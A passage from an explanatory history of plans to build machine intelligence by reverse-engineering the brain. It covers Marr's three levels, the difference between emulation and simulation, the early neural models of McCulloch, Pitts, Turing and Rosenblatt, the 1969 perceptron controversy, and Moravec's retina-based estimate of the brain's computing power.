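# Roadmaps for building machine intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, and how they have fared

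## What does it mean to reverse-engineer the brain?

Reverse engineering means working out the parts and principles that make a finished system work, in order to build something that does the same. Engineers do it to competitors' chips. Since the 1940s, researchers have proposed doing it to the brain in the hope of building intelligent machines, and some have published roadmaps that set out a goal, the steps towards it and usually the dates. In *Building a Behaving Brain*, the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith describes the procedure as identifying the components, working out how each operates and how together they produce the behaviour of the whole, and then building a similar product. For a system as complicated as a brain, that product is usually software.

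In February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering included reverse-engineering the brain in its list of 14 grand challenges for the century. The computer scientist Dharmendra Modha (2008), in *Reverse-engineer the brain*, reproduced the Academy's case in full. The Academy argued that general-purpose AI had stayed out of reach partly because its designers had paid little attention to real brains. It also hoped for medical benefits, such as chips that carry signals around damaged tissue and computer models for testing drugs. The National Academy of Engineering's *NAE Grand Challenges for Engineering* (2017) calls the advances in AI and medicine "dual benefits". Large brain projects often have both goals, and readers can easily mistake a promise about medicine for a promise about AI.

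### The parts of a brain

A brain works through nerve cells, or neurons, which send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, down their output fibres. At the end of the fibre, a spike releases small molecules (neurotransmitters) that cross a junction called a synapse and make the next cell more or less likely to fire. How fast a neuron fires depends on the sum of the inputs at its synapses. Some neurons fire in rapid bursts, and much of mental function seems to depend on many neurons firing in synchrony. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, which is the usual explanation of how a brain learns.

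The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and the neocortex is its largest part. Many roadmaps concentrate on it in the belief that it is the seat of general intelligence. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses.

Scientific papers commonly give 86 billion as the number of neurons in a human brain, but the average is less certain than that figure suggests. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the figure comes from a 2009 count of four men's brains, a sample that can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women, and its data put the average between 61 and 73 billion, a difference for which nobody has a clear explanation.

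Synapses are even harder to count, and the usual estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ comes from multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, David Marr (1982) put that average at about 10,000, which for 86 billion neurons gives nearly 10¹⁵. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, reports about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre sample of mouse visual cortex. That is roughly 4,400 synapses per neuron, which would give a human brain a little under 4 × 10¹⁴. Neurons vary greatly in how many connections they make, so both estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

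### The argument from existence

All the plans share one argument. The brain is a physical system and it is intelligent, so a machine that did what the brain does would be intelligent too.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues from three premises that brain emulation will lead to AI. The first is that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. The second is that people will be able to emulate that machine before long. The third is that if they emulate it, there will be AI, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision stops people from using this ability.

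Philosophers have disputed each step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism that uses unusual quantum processes, and that Dreyfus's objection applies to machines that follow symbolic rules. In either case, engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same processes as the brain. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a machine might match a person's behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, which seems fair here because the roadmaps are mostly about building machines that can do things. Someone who believes that thinking involves a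 non-physical process can still reject the first premise.

For anyone planning a project, the most important premise is that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain "before long", but its support is thin. Chalmers derives it from the claim that we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and he takes "before long" to mean within centuries. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) at Oxford conceded in *Whole Brain Emulation*, an early roadmap for copying brains, that a process can be computable without being feasible to compute. The argument shows that machine intelligence is possible, but not when to expect it.

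Copying the brain may not be the quickest way to build machine intelligence. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the DeepMind researchers Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, makes the best case for looking at the brain. It argues that there are a vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine, that probably very few of them work, and that engineers should study the brain because it is the only existing proof that any of them does. This argument supports taking hints from the brain much more strongly than it supports rebuilding one.

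People on both sides cite the history of flight. In its 2008 text, the Academy complained that the pioneers of AI had approached thinking as aeronautical engineers approached flying, "without much learning from birds". The comparison is an odd one for this complaint, because the aeronautical engineers succeeded. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience needs engineers*, an essay by a neuroscientist in a Cambridge engineering department, gives a fuller account. Successful aircraft designers gave up flapping wings and produced thrust by other means, but many early insights into the shape of wings, and into how wings and tails steer and stabilize a flyer, came from watching birds. The principle of lift carried over to aircraft, but someone first had to identify it as the part worth copying.

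Nobody yet knows how much of a brain's detail a model must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom framed the difficulty as one of scale separation, or whether a system's large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking its small-scale details. One can reproduce what a computer does by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the electric currents underneath, because small changes in the currents don't affect the logic. Predicting the large movements of a turbulent fluid, however, requires following the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels at which one might model a brain, from modules like those in classic AI programs, through networks of spiking neurons, down to proteins and quantum interactions. Their proposal assumes that below some level the details stop mattering, and they wrote that the project is infeasible if no such level exists. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli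 and colleagues still considered the question unresolved. They listed details that might matter, including particular proteins, direct electrical junctions between cells, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

### Marr's three levels

The most useful tool for deciding what to copy from the brain comes from Marr, who developed it after becoming dissatisfied with his own earlier theory. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, is a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million large cells could learn more than 200 patterns. He came to feel that even if the theory was right, it explained little, because no one could use it to program a mechanical arm. Recordings from single cells had the same defect, since finding a neuron that responds to hands does not enable anyone to write a program that detects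 them.

Marr decided that researchers still lacked an account of the problem the cells were solving. His example is a supermarket cash register, which one can describe at three levels.

- **The problem.** The register adds. One can also say why it adds and does not, for instance, multiply. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which the goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. These conditions together define addition, so addition is the right operation for the job.
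- **The algorithm.** To add, the register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure for combining them. With ordinary decimal numerals the procedure is the one children learn: add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds nine, move left. Binary numerals would need different rules, and Roman numerals would make the work miserable.
- **The physical implementation.** A register may run the procedure on cogs or on transistors. A child runs the same procedure on neurons. Marr's more extreme case is a machine that plays noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable method and consists of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden building set.

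The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can solve the same problem, and many devices can run the same algorithm, though some algorithms suit a device better than others. Connections are easier to add in a brain, where fibres grow in three dimensions, than on a flat chip, so a method that suits one may work poorly on the other. Marr thought the level of the problem mattered most for understanding, and said that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

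### What each kind of plan copies

Some plans aim to build a computer model of brain tissue that reproduces the shapes of the cells, the currents through their membranes, and the chemistry of the synapses. They model the brain at Marr's physical level, in as much detail as the computer can handle. The European Union's Human Brain Project is the best-known example. Eliasmith estimates that the project's models use hundreds of equations per neuron, while simpler spiking models use a few.

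Other plans start from the wiring. They aim to scan one particular brain, extract its connectome and run the result as software. Sandberg and Bostrom held that this needs no theory of how the brain as a whole works, only a complete database of its parts and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. Intelligence would then emerge whether or not the builders understood it. This need not contradict Marr, who was writing about what it takes to understand a brain, not to copy one. But Sandberg and Bostrom admitted that without some understanding of function, nobody can tell which data to record or test whether the copy works.

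In a third family of plans, researchers look for the brain's learning *algorithm*. If the cortex learns by some general method, they need only find that method and don't have to reproduce the cells. R&D World's *Moonshot Brain Studies push Computer Science Boundaries, bring AI Closer to Reality* (2016) reported that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, had awarded Harvard over $28 million for one such project. The team was to record activity in visual cortex, map the wiring of the same tissue and derive better learning algorithms from the two.

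Engineers of neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses, borrow the brain's *style of hardware*, mostly to save energy. By Eliasmith's figures, a brain runs on about 25 watts and a desktop computer on hundreds, even though the brain's synapses fail much of the time. *We're emulating the brain*, the web page of one such group at Stanford University, gives the aim as reverse-engineering "principles of neural design" to make computing efficient and scalable. This work is also at Marr's physical level, but it doesn't require a map of an actual brain.

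The least literal approach takes only *loose ideas* from the brain. Hassabis and colleagues put their own research in this category, at Marr's levels of problem and algorithm. They treat biological plausibility as a guide they may ignore when something else works. Artificial neural networks, in which training adjusts the strengths of connections between simple numerical units, began this way.

The categories are not clear-cut. Eliasmith's own model, Spaun, uses simple spiking neurons but arranges them into about twenty regions based on known anatomy, with an eye for input and an arm for output. It copies the division of labour among brain areas rather than the detailed wiring of a connectome or a single algorithm. Still, a rule of thumb from Sandberg and Bostrom holds across most of the range. Copying the brain at a more abstract level requires more understanding of how it computes, while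 copying it closer to the molecular level requires more computing power.

### Simulation and emulation

The standard for success in reverse-engineering the brain depends on whether the goal is a simulation or an emulation. People often use the two words interchangeably, but Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing them. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside it. An emulation produces those outputs because it implements the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

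Sandberg and Bostrom give the idea a mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let a function *g* turn the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if, when started from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No brain could be emulated under a strict reading of this definition, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial difference grows until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an emulation do something the original might have done, given the same noise.

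Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but it is a simulation. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably generate a plausible one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

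Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation" by a set of requirements, including the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types and the capacity of synapses to change. A model that meets these requirements qualifies as a candidate but may still resemble the brain poorly, because fidelity must be measured separately against the living brain. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons.

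Other researchers use these terms more loosely. Neuroscientists call almost any computer model of brain tissue a "simulation", and the Stanford group uses "emulating" for chips that share some design principles with neurons. The strict sense matters most for plans to copy a brain's wiring, because their backers want the copy to behave like that particular brain. An engineer looking for a learning algorithm doesn't need to simulate or emulate any particular brain.

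| What the plan copies | Data it needs | What its backers promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Cell shapes and types, membrane currents, synaptic chemistry, anatomy | A model for studying disease and testing treatments; in some versions, an intelligent machine |
| Wiring | A connectome of the whole brain, plus recordings or molecular labels that show how each cell and synapse behaves | Software that behaves as the scanned brain would |
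| Algorithm | Recordings from a piece of cortex and a map of its connections | Better learning algorithms, perhaps a general one |
| Hardware style | General facts about how neurons signal | Computing on much less energy |
| Loose ideas | Published findings from neuroscience and psychology | New algorithms, and hints about which existing ones deserve more work |

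## What did the first computer scientists plan and predict?

### Neurons as logic gates

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, which treats the brain as a computing device. They reduced the neuron to a switch that is on or off at each tick of a clock. A model neuron fires if the number of excitatory inputs active at the previous tick reached its threshold and all of its inhibitory inputs were inactive.

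Such neurons work as logic gates. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two computes AND, because it fires only when both inputs are active. With a threshold of one, it computes OR. A neuron computes NOT if it fires constantly unless an inhibitory input stops it. A designer can wire these three gates into any formula of elementary logic and add memory by letting a pulse circulate in a ring of neurons. Istrail and Marcus report in *Turing and von Neumann's Brains and their Computers* that the mathematician John von Neumann took the result to mean that a suitable finite network can do anything someone can describe completely and unambiguously.

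McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the mind and were not planning to build a machine. *Warren and Walter*, a memoir by a colleague who helped draw the figures for their 1943 paper, says they wanted to understand how a brain could be "the mechanism for mental process". The memoir also says that neither man then knew Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, which defined an abstract universal computer. This must be mistaken, because the 1943 paper compares its networks with Turing's machines.

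Abraham notes that scholars have treated the paper as a foundation both of AI that manipulates symbols by rules and of artificial neural networks. Both claims are reasonable, because if neurons only do logic, an engineer could either use any logical machine without imitating neurons or build networks of artificial ones. But the networks of 1943 had fixed connections, so somebody had to design the wiring for each task.

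### Turing's infant cortex

In 1948 Turing wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he had been designing a computer. He began with the most literal plan, which was to replace every part of a man with machinery, using cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, wheels, and some kind of electronic brain. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impracticable. The machine would be immense, and it would have to roam the countryside to learn anything for itself, which would endanger the public.

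He saw little point in copying nerves either. Engineers could build fairly accurate electrical models of them, he wrote, but that would be like working on cars that walk when wheels are available. Electronic circuits could already carry and store information, which he thought were the properties of nerves that mattered.

Turing did borrow an idea about how the brain becomes organized. He suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", with largely random connections, and that training organizes it. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) consider him probably the first person to think of building computers from randomly connected, neuron-like elements.

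Each of Turing's units is in state 0 or 1 and takes inputs from two units, one of which may be itself. At each tick it multiplies the two inputs' previous states and subtracts the product from 1. It therefore goes to 0 if both inputs were 1, and otherwise to 1. Turing gave an example with five units:

| Unit | Inputs from units | Start | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
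| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the start, units 2 and 5 are both on, so unit 5 turns off at the first tick. Every other unit has at least one input that is off, so all of them are on. By tick 3 the network is alternating between two patterns, which it does forever.

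Turing made such a network trainable by putting a small device on every connection. A trainer sets each device either to invert the signal or to block it by sending a constant 1. Turing claimed that with enough units and the right settings, the network could do any job, and could even act as a universal computer.

Copeland and Proudfoot found that this is false for the network as Turing defined it. When both of a unit's connections invert, the unit computes OR. When one is blocked, the unit repeats the other input, and when both are blocked, it stays at 0. Turning an input on can therefore never turn an output off, so the network cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The problem is easy to fix by putting two devices in series on each connection.

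The larger gap was that Turing had no procedure for finding the right settings. He proposed to program "teaching policies" into a computer, let it run, and then break in like an "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made. He got a little further with a different machine, which had a table of mostly blank rules instead of neurons. When the machine reached a blank, it filled in a random, tentative entry. A pleasure signal from the trainer made all tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erased them. On paper, Turing trained a version with an added memory tape into a universal computer. He later admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

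Turing's plan had almost no influence. The report stayed unpublished until 1968, and he moved on to the mathematics of biological growth. In 1954, the year he died, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark at MIT ran the first computer simulation of a small neural network, apparently without knowing about Turing's work.

### The fifty-year forecast

Turing made his best-known prediction in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of about 10⁹ bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

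Turing cited estimates that the brain could store between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end and thought only a very small fraction of this storage served the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He did not consider speed an obstacle, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

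The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that sixty people could finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away. This is correct only if the program fills the entire store and everyone works every day of the year (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹).

Turing therefore preferred to program a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. An experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones. This resembles evolution, but he expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix.

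By 2000 a home computer had about the predicted billion bits of memory (125 megabytes), but the predicted programs did not exist. In 2014 the organizers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test after convincing a third of the judges that it was human. It was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and poor English.

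In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, published much better evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They kept Turing's three-party design. Each interrogator spent five minutes in two simultaneous typed conversations, one with another participant and one with a program, and then decided which partner was human. The participants, who were students and paid online volunteers, played about a thousand games.

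When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, interrogators picked it over the real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, passed in 56 per cent. Without the persona, the rates were 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for Llama 3.1. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed in 23 per cent of its games, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o passed in 21 per cent.

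Turing predicted that interrogators would be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. Both of the stronger models reached that threshold even without a persona, about twenty-five years late. ELIZA's score suggests that the threshold is low and that the 2014 result shows little, but the scores with the persona are far above it.

Turing's estimate of the resources needed was less accurate than his date. The Llama model has 405 billion numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at the usual precision, thousands of times his estimate. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion fragments of text, which is not much like a child's education. But Turing was right that programmers would not write such a machine line by line, and that its teachers would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside.

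### Von Neumann's objections

Von Neumann, who set out the design that most computers still follow, had drawn a discouraging conclusion from McCulloch and Pitts's work. He explained it in a letter of 29 November 1946 to Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Von Neumann wrote that, by choosing to study the human nervous system, they had picked "the most complicated object under the sun".

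One of von Neumann's objections was logical. Turing, McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a neural mechanism can carry out any definite procedure. But if for any behaviour there is a network that can produce it, then watching the behaviour gives no clue to which network the brain uses. Only microscopic work on the cells can settle that. In passages that Istrail and Marcus quote, von Neumann calls the situation "rather worse than before" the discovery. McCulloch accepted the point. Lamm recounts in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* that after a 1948 lecture by von Neumann, McCulloch remarked that his own results did not explain how the nervous system achieved anything in particular.

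The other objection was that neurologists' instruments were too crude. Von Neumann compared the neurology of his day to studying the ENIAC, a room-sized early computer, with no instrument smaller than two feet across and no way of intervening "more delicate than playing with a fire hose". The brain also had a million times as many units as the ENIAC. It depended on hormones, which do not work like switches, and almost every feedback loop passed through both neurons and hormones.

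John von Neumann wanted to begin with something much simpler than the brain, and proposed reaching a complete understanding of viruses, including those that infect bacteria. Viruses are smaller than a cell, yet they reproduce. This led him to his theory of self-reproducing machines.

Von Neumann continued to compare brains with computers, though carefully. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he treated neurons as "black boxes" with simple, fixed responses so that he could study how they combine. He warned that this was a poor way to find out whether real neurons respond like that.

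Von Neumann's last work on the subject was a set of lectures for Yale that he was too ill to give. They appeared after his death as *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). He wrote that the nervous system looks digital at first sight, because a neuron either fires or does not. But most of the book is about how brains and computers differ, as Peters (2018) stresses in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*. Neurons were vastly smaller than artificial components and at least a thousand times slower, and brains do many things at once, while computers of the time did one thing after another.

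Von Neumann argued in the book that nerve signals are too imprecise for the brain to calculate the way a computer does. In a long calculation, each step inherits the rounding errors of the steps before it, so computers of the time worked to ten or twelve decimal places. A brain that calculated in the same way would need at least as many. He considered this absurd, because nerves seem to signal quantities by how often they fire, which is accurate to two or three places at best. He concluded that the brain uses a statistical code and shorter chains of steps, and that its internal language is not the language of mathematics.

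Readers still disagree about what von Neumann meant. In a foreword to the 2012 edition, the futurist Ray Kurzweil credits him with establishing "the essential equivalence" of brain and computer. Peters thinks the book shows the reverse. Kurzweil relies on Turing's result that one computer can imitate any other, and Peters relies on von Neumann's account of how the brain and the computer work. Both can be right, but only the account of how they work helps an engineer decide what to build, and in it von Neumann mostly reported that the brain's methods were unknown.

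### Dartmouth and the ten-year predictions

Artificial intelligence got its name in August 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money for ten people to work for two months, and expected "a significant advance" on at least one of seven topics. The third topic, "neuron nets", was how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. The proposal credited several groups, including McCulloch and Pitts, and Farley and Clark, with partial results and said that the problem needed more theory.

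Neural networks were therefore part of AI from the start. Minsky had built a machine of about forty artificial neurons in 1951, and Rochester was using an IBM computer to test a theory of how connections between neurons strengthen with use. But the 1956 workshop produced no joint breakthrough, and its most impressive exhibit was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that used no artificial neurons and proved theorems in logic by searching through possible steps.

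Newell and Simon were also reverse-engineering intelligence, but they studied human reasoning instead of nerve cells. In Marr's terms, they wanted to find the algorithm and did not care about the hardware. In a November 1957 talk, published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*, they made four predictions for the following ten years. Simon added a broader one in 1965.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
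|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules exclude it | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | Hard to date; in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
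| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs | 1967 | Has not happened, though computer models became common in the study of thinking |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1985 | Missed |

Newell and Simon's predictions about chess and theorems came true, but took about forty years instead of ten. Turing, who had allowed fifty years, was wrong by a much smaller proportion. He had at least tried to estimate how much work the programming would take, while Newell and Simon extrapolated from a few early successes.

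### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, supplied what Turing's plan lacked, a rule by which a network adjusts its own connections. He called his network the perceptron. It has a layer of sensors, a layer of "association units" with fixed and largely random connections to the sensors, and one or more output units. Training changes only the connections to the output units.

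In the simplest version, a single output unit has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and gives an output *y*:

*y* = 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* > 0, and otherwise *y* = 0

The trainer shows it an example whose correct answer is *t*. If the output is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, each weight moves in the direction that would have helped:

*w*ᵢ → *w*ᵢ + (*t* − *y*)*x*ᵢ,  *b* → *b* + (*t* − *y*)

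Suppose that the unit is to learn OR, that all three numbers start at zero, and that the trainer goes repeatedly through the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The unit makes four mistakes:

| Pass | Input | Weighted sum | Output | Correct answer | New *w*₁, *w*₂, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
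| 3 | (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

On the fourth pass it gets every case right, so it has learned OR. Rosenblatt and others proved that whenever a correct set of weights exists, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

No values of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are correct for XOR. The input (0,0) requires *b* to be zero or less, while (0,1) and (1,0) require *w*₂ + *b* and *w*₁ + *b* to be positive. Their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, is then positive, and since *b* isn't, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must be positive too. But then the unit outputs 1 for the input (1,1), where the correct output is 0. If training starts from zero and uses the same order as before, the unit gets all four examples wrong from the third pass on, and each pass ends with the same weights as the one before.

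In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded the work, demonstrated a simulated perceptron on an IBM computer. After fifty trials it could distinguish cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to the article, a first machine that could read and write would be ready in about a year and cost $100,000, and later ones would recognize people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

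The machine, the Mark I, was ready for the public in 1960. It had 400 light sensors in a square grid, 512 association units and eight outputs, and it stored its weights as the positions of dials turned by small electric motors. It learned to distinguish simple shapes and letters of the alphabet without a program for the task, which was a real achievement but far short of reading and writing. Machines took about another half-century to recognize people and translate speech, and nothing in the work supported the predictions of reproduction and consciousness.

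When Rosenblatt presented the perceptron in London in 1958, at the laboratory for which Turing had written his report, the cyberneticist Stafford Beer complained of "tendencies to exaggerated claims". According to Copeland and Proudfoot, Rosenblatt had overlooked the British researcher Albert Uttley, whose machines also learned. Rosenblatt soon acknowledged Uttley generously, and later wrote that Farley and Clark's method of generalizing from patterns was essentially the one simple perceptrons used.

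### The 1969 book and the contest for money

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can compute. A perceptron can solve XOR if it has an association unit that receives both inputs, so XOR alone would have been a weak objection. Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even, which is XOR on a larger scale, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that takes input from every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units whose number of inputs grows with the size of the image. Combining many small, local observations therefore does not work for these tasks.

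The proofs cover networks with one trainable layer. A network with a second layer can compute XOR. One unit computes OR, a second computes AND, and an output unit subtracts the second from the first. McCulloch and Pitts could have wired this by hand in 1943. But nobody had a good rule for training the middle units, because the trainer knows the correct answer for the output unit but not for them. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgment was that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile".

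Most of the field thought the book had settled the question. Papert (1988) later wrote that people had read it as proof that neural networks were dead as models of the mind, when it had shown "something much less than this". He also admitted that some hostility lay behind the work, along with a belief that networks were drawing away money and research effort.

The difference in funding mattered. Rosenblatt relied largely on the Navy, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was putting much larger sums into symbolic AI at MIT and elsewhere. *The Perceptron's Fall*, an unsigned online history from KubeDojo, attributes this comparison to the Navy research official Marvin Denicoff, as quoted by the sociologist Mikel Olazaran.

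Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, draws on interviews with people who took part in the controversy. He argues that evidence can always be interpreted in more than one way, and that one side's technical superiority is a result of a controversy ending, so it cannot explain why the controversy ended. On this view, the proofs counted as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI was already an established field with its own laboratories and funding.

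This is convincing about how people read the book, since they could have taken the same theorems as a reason to look for a way to train more layers. It is less convincing as a complete explanation, because researchers had already looked. In his later *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (1993), Olazaran himself calls multilayer training a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back the rest of an advance. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford and another at the Stanford Research Institute had both built networks with more than one layer, but neither found a satisfactory way to train all the layers, and both moved on to other work. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

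Computers were also a constraint. A reader's comment on the online essay *The perceptron controversy* notes that early machines saved money by using one small circuit repeatedly, whereas a neural network needs a great many connections working in parallel. Special hardware would have been possible but very expensive. So even if someone had found the training method in 1969, large networks would probably not have been practical until later.

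Olazaran dates the reopening of the controversy to the late 1980s. By then researchers had shown that backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, could train the middle layers, and small networks were learning XOR from examples. According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, Papert conceded that neural networks had become the new favourite. His and Minsky's theorems are still correct for the networks they describe, but they were wrong about additional layers, for which they had offered no proof.

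## How much computing does a brain need, and were the forecast dates right?

In 1969 computers were too weak to run large neural networks, regardless of what anyone knew about training them. Some later forecasters concluded that the growth of computing power would largely decide when machine intelligence arrived. They estimated how much computing a brain does, extended the trend in computer prices to find when a cheap machine could do as much, and based their forecasts on that date.

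Estimates of the brain's computing power usually use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a basic arithmetic step on a pair of numbers. Older estimates count computer instructions or unspecified "calculations". These units are not equivalent, but the differences between them are small compared with the disagreements about how much computing the brain does.

### Scaling up from the retina

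One method is to find a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate and scale up from there. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image.
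2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10¹⁴.

Moravec used chess to support the result. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of a thirtieth. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have been just as plausible. How much computing chess requires also depends heavily on the program. In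 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

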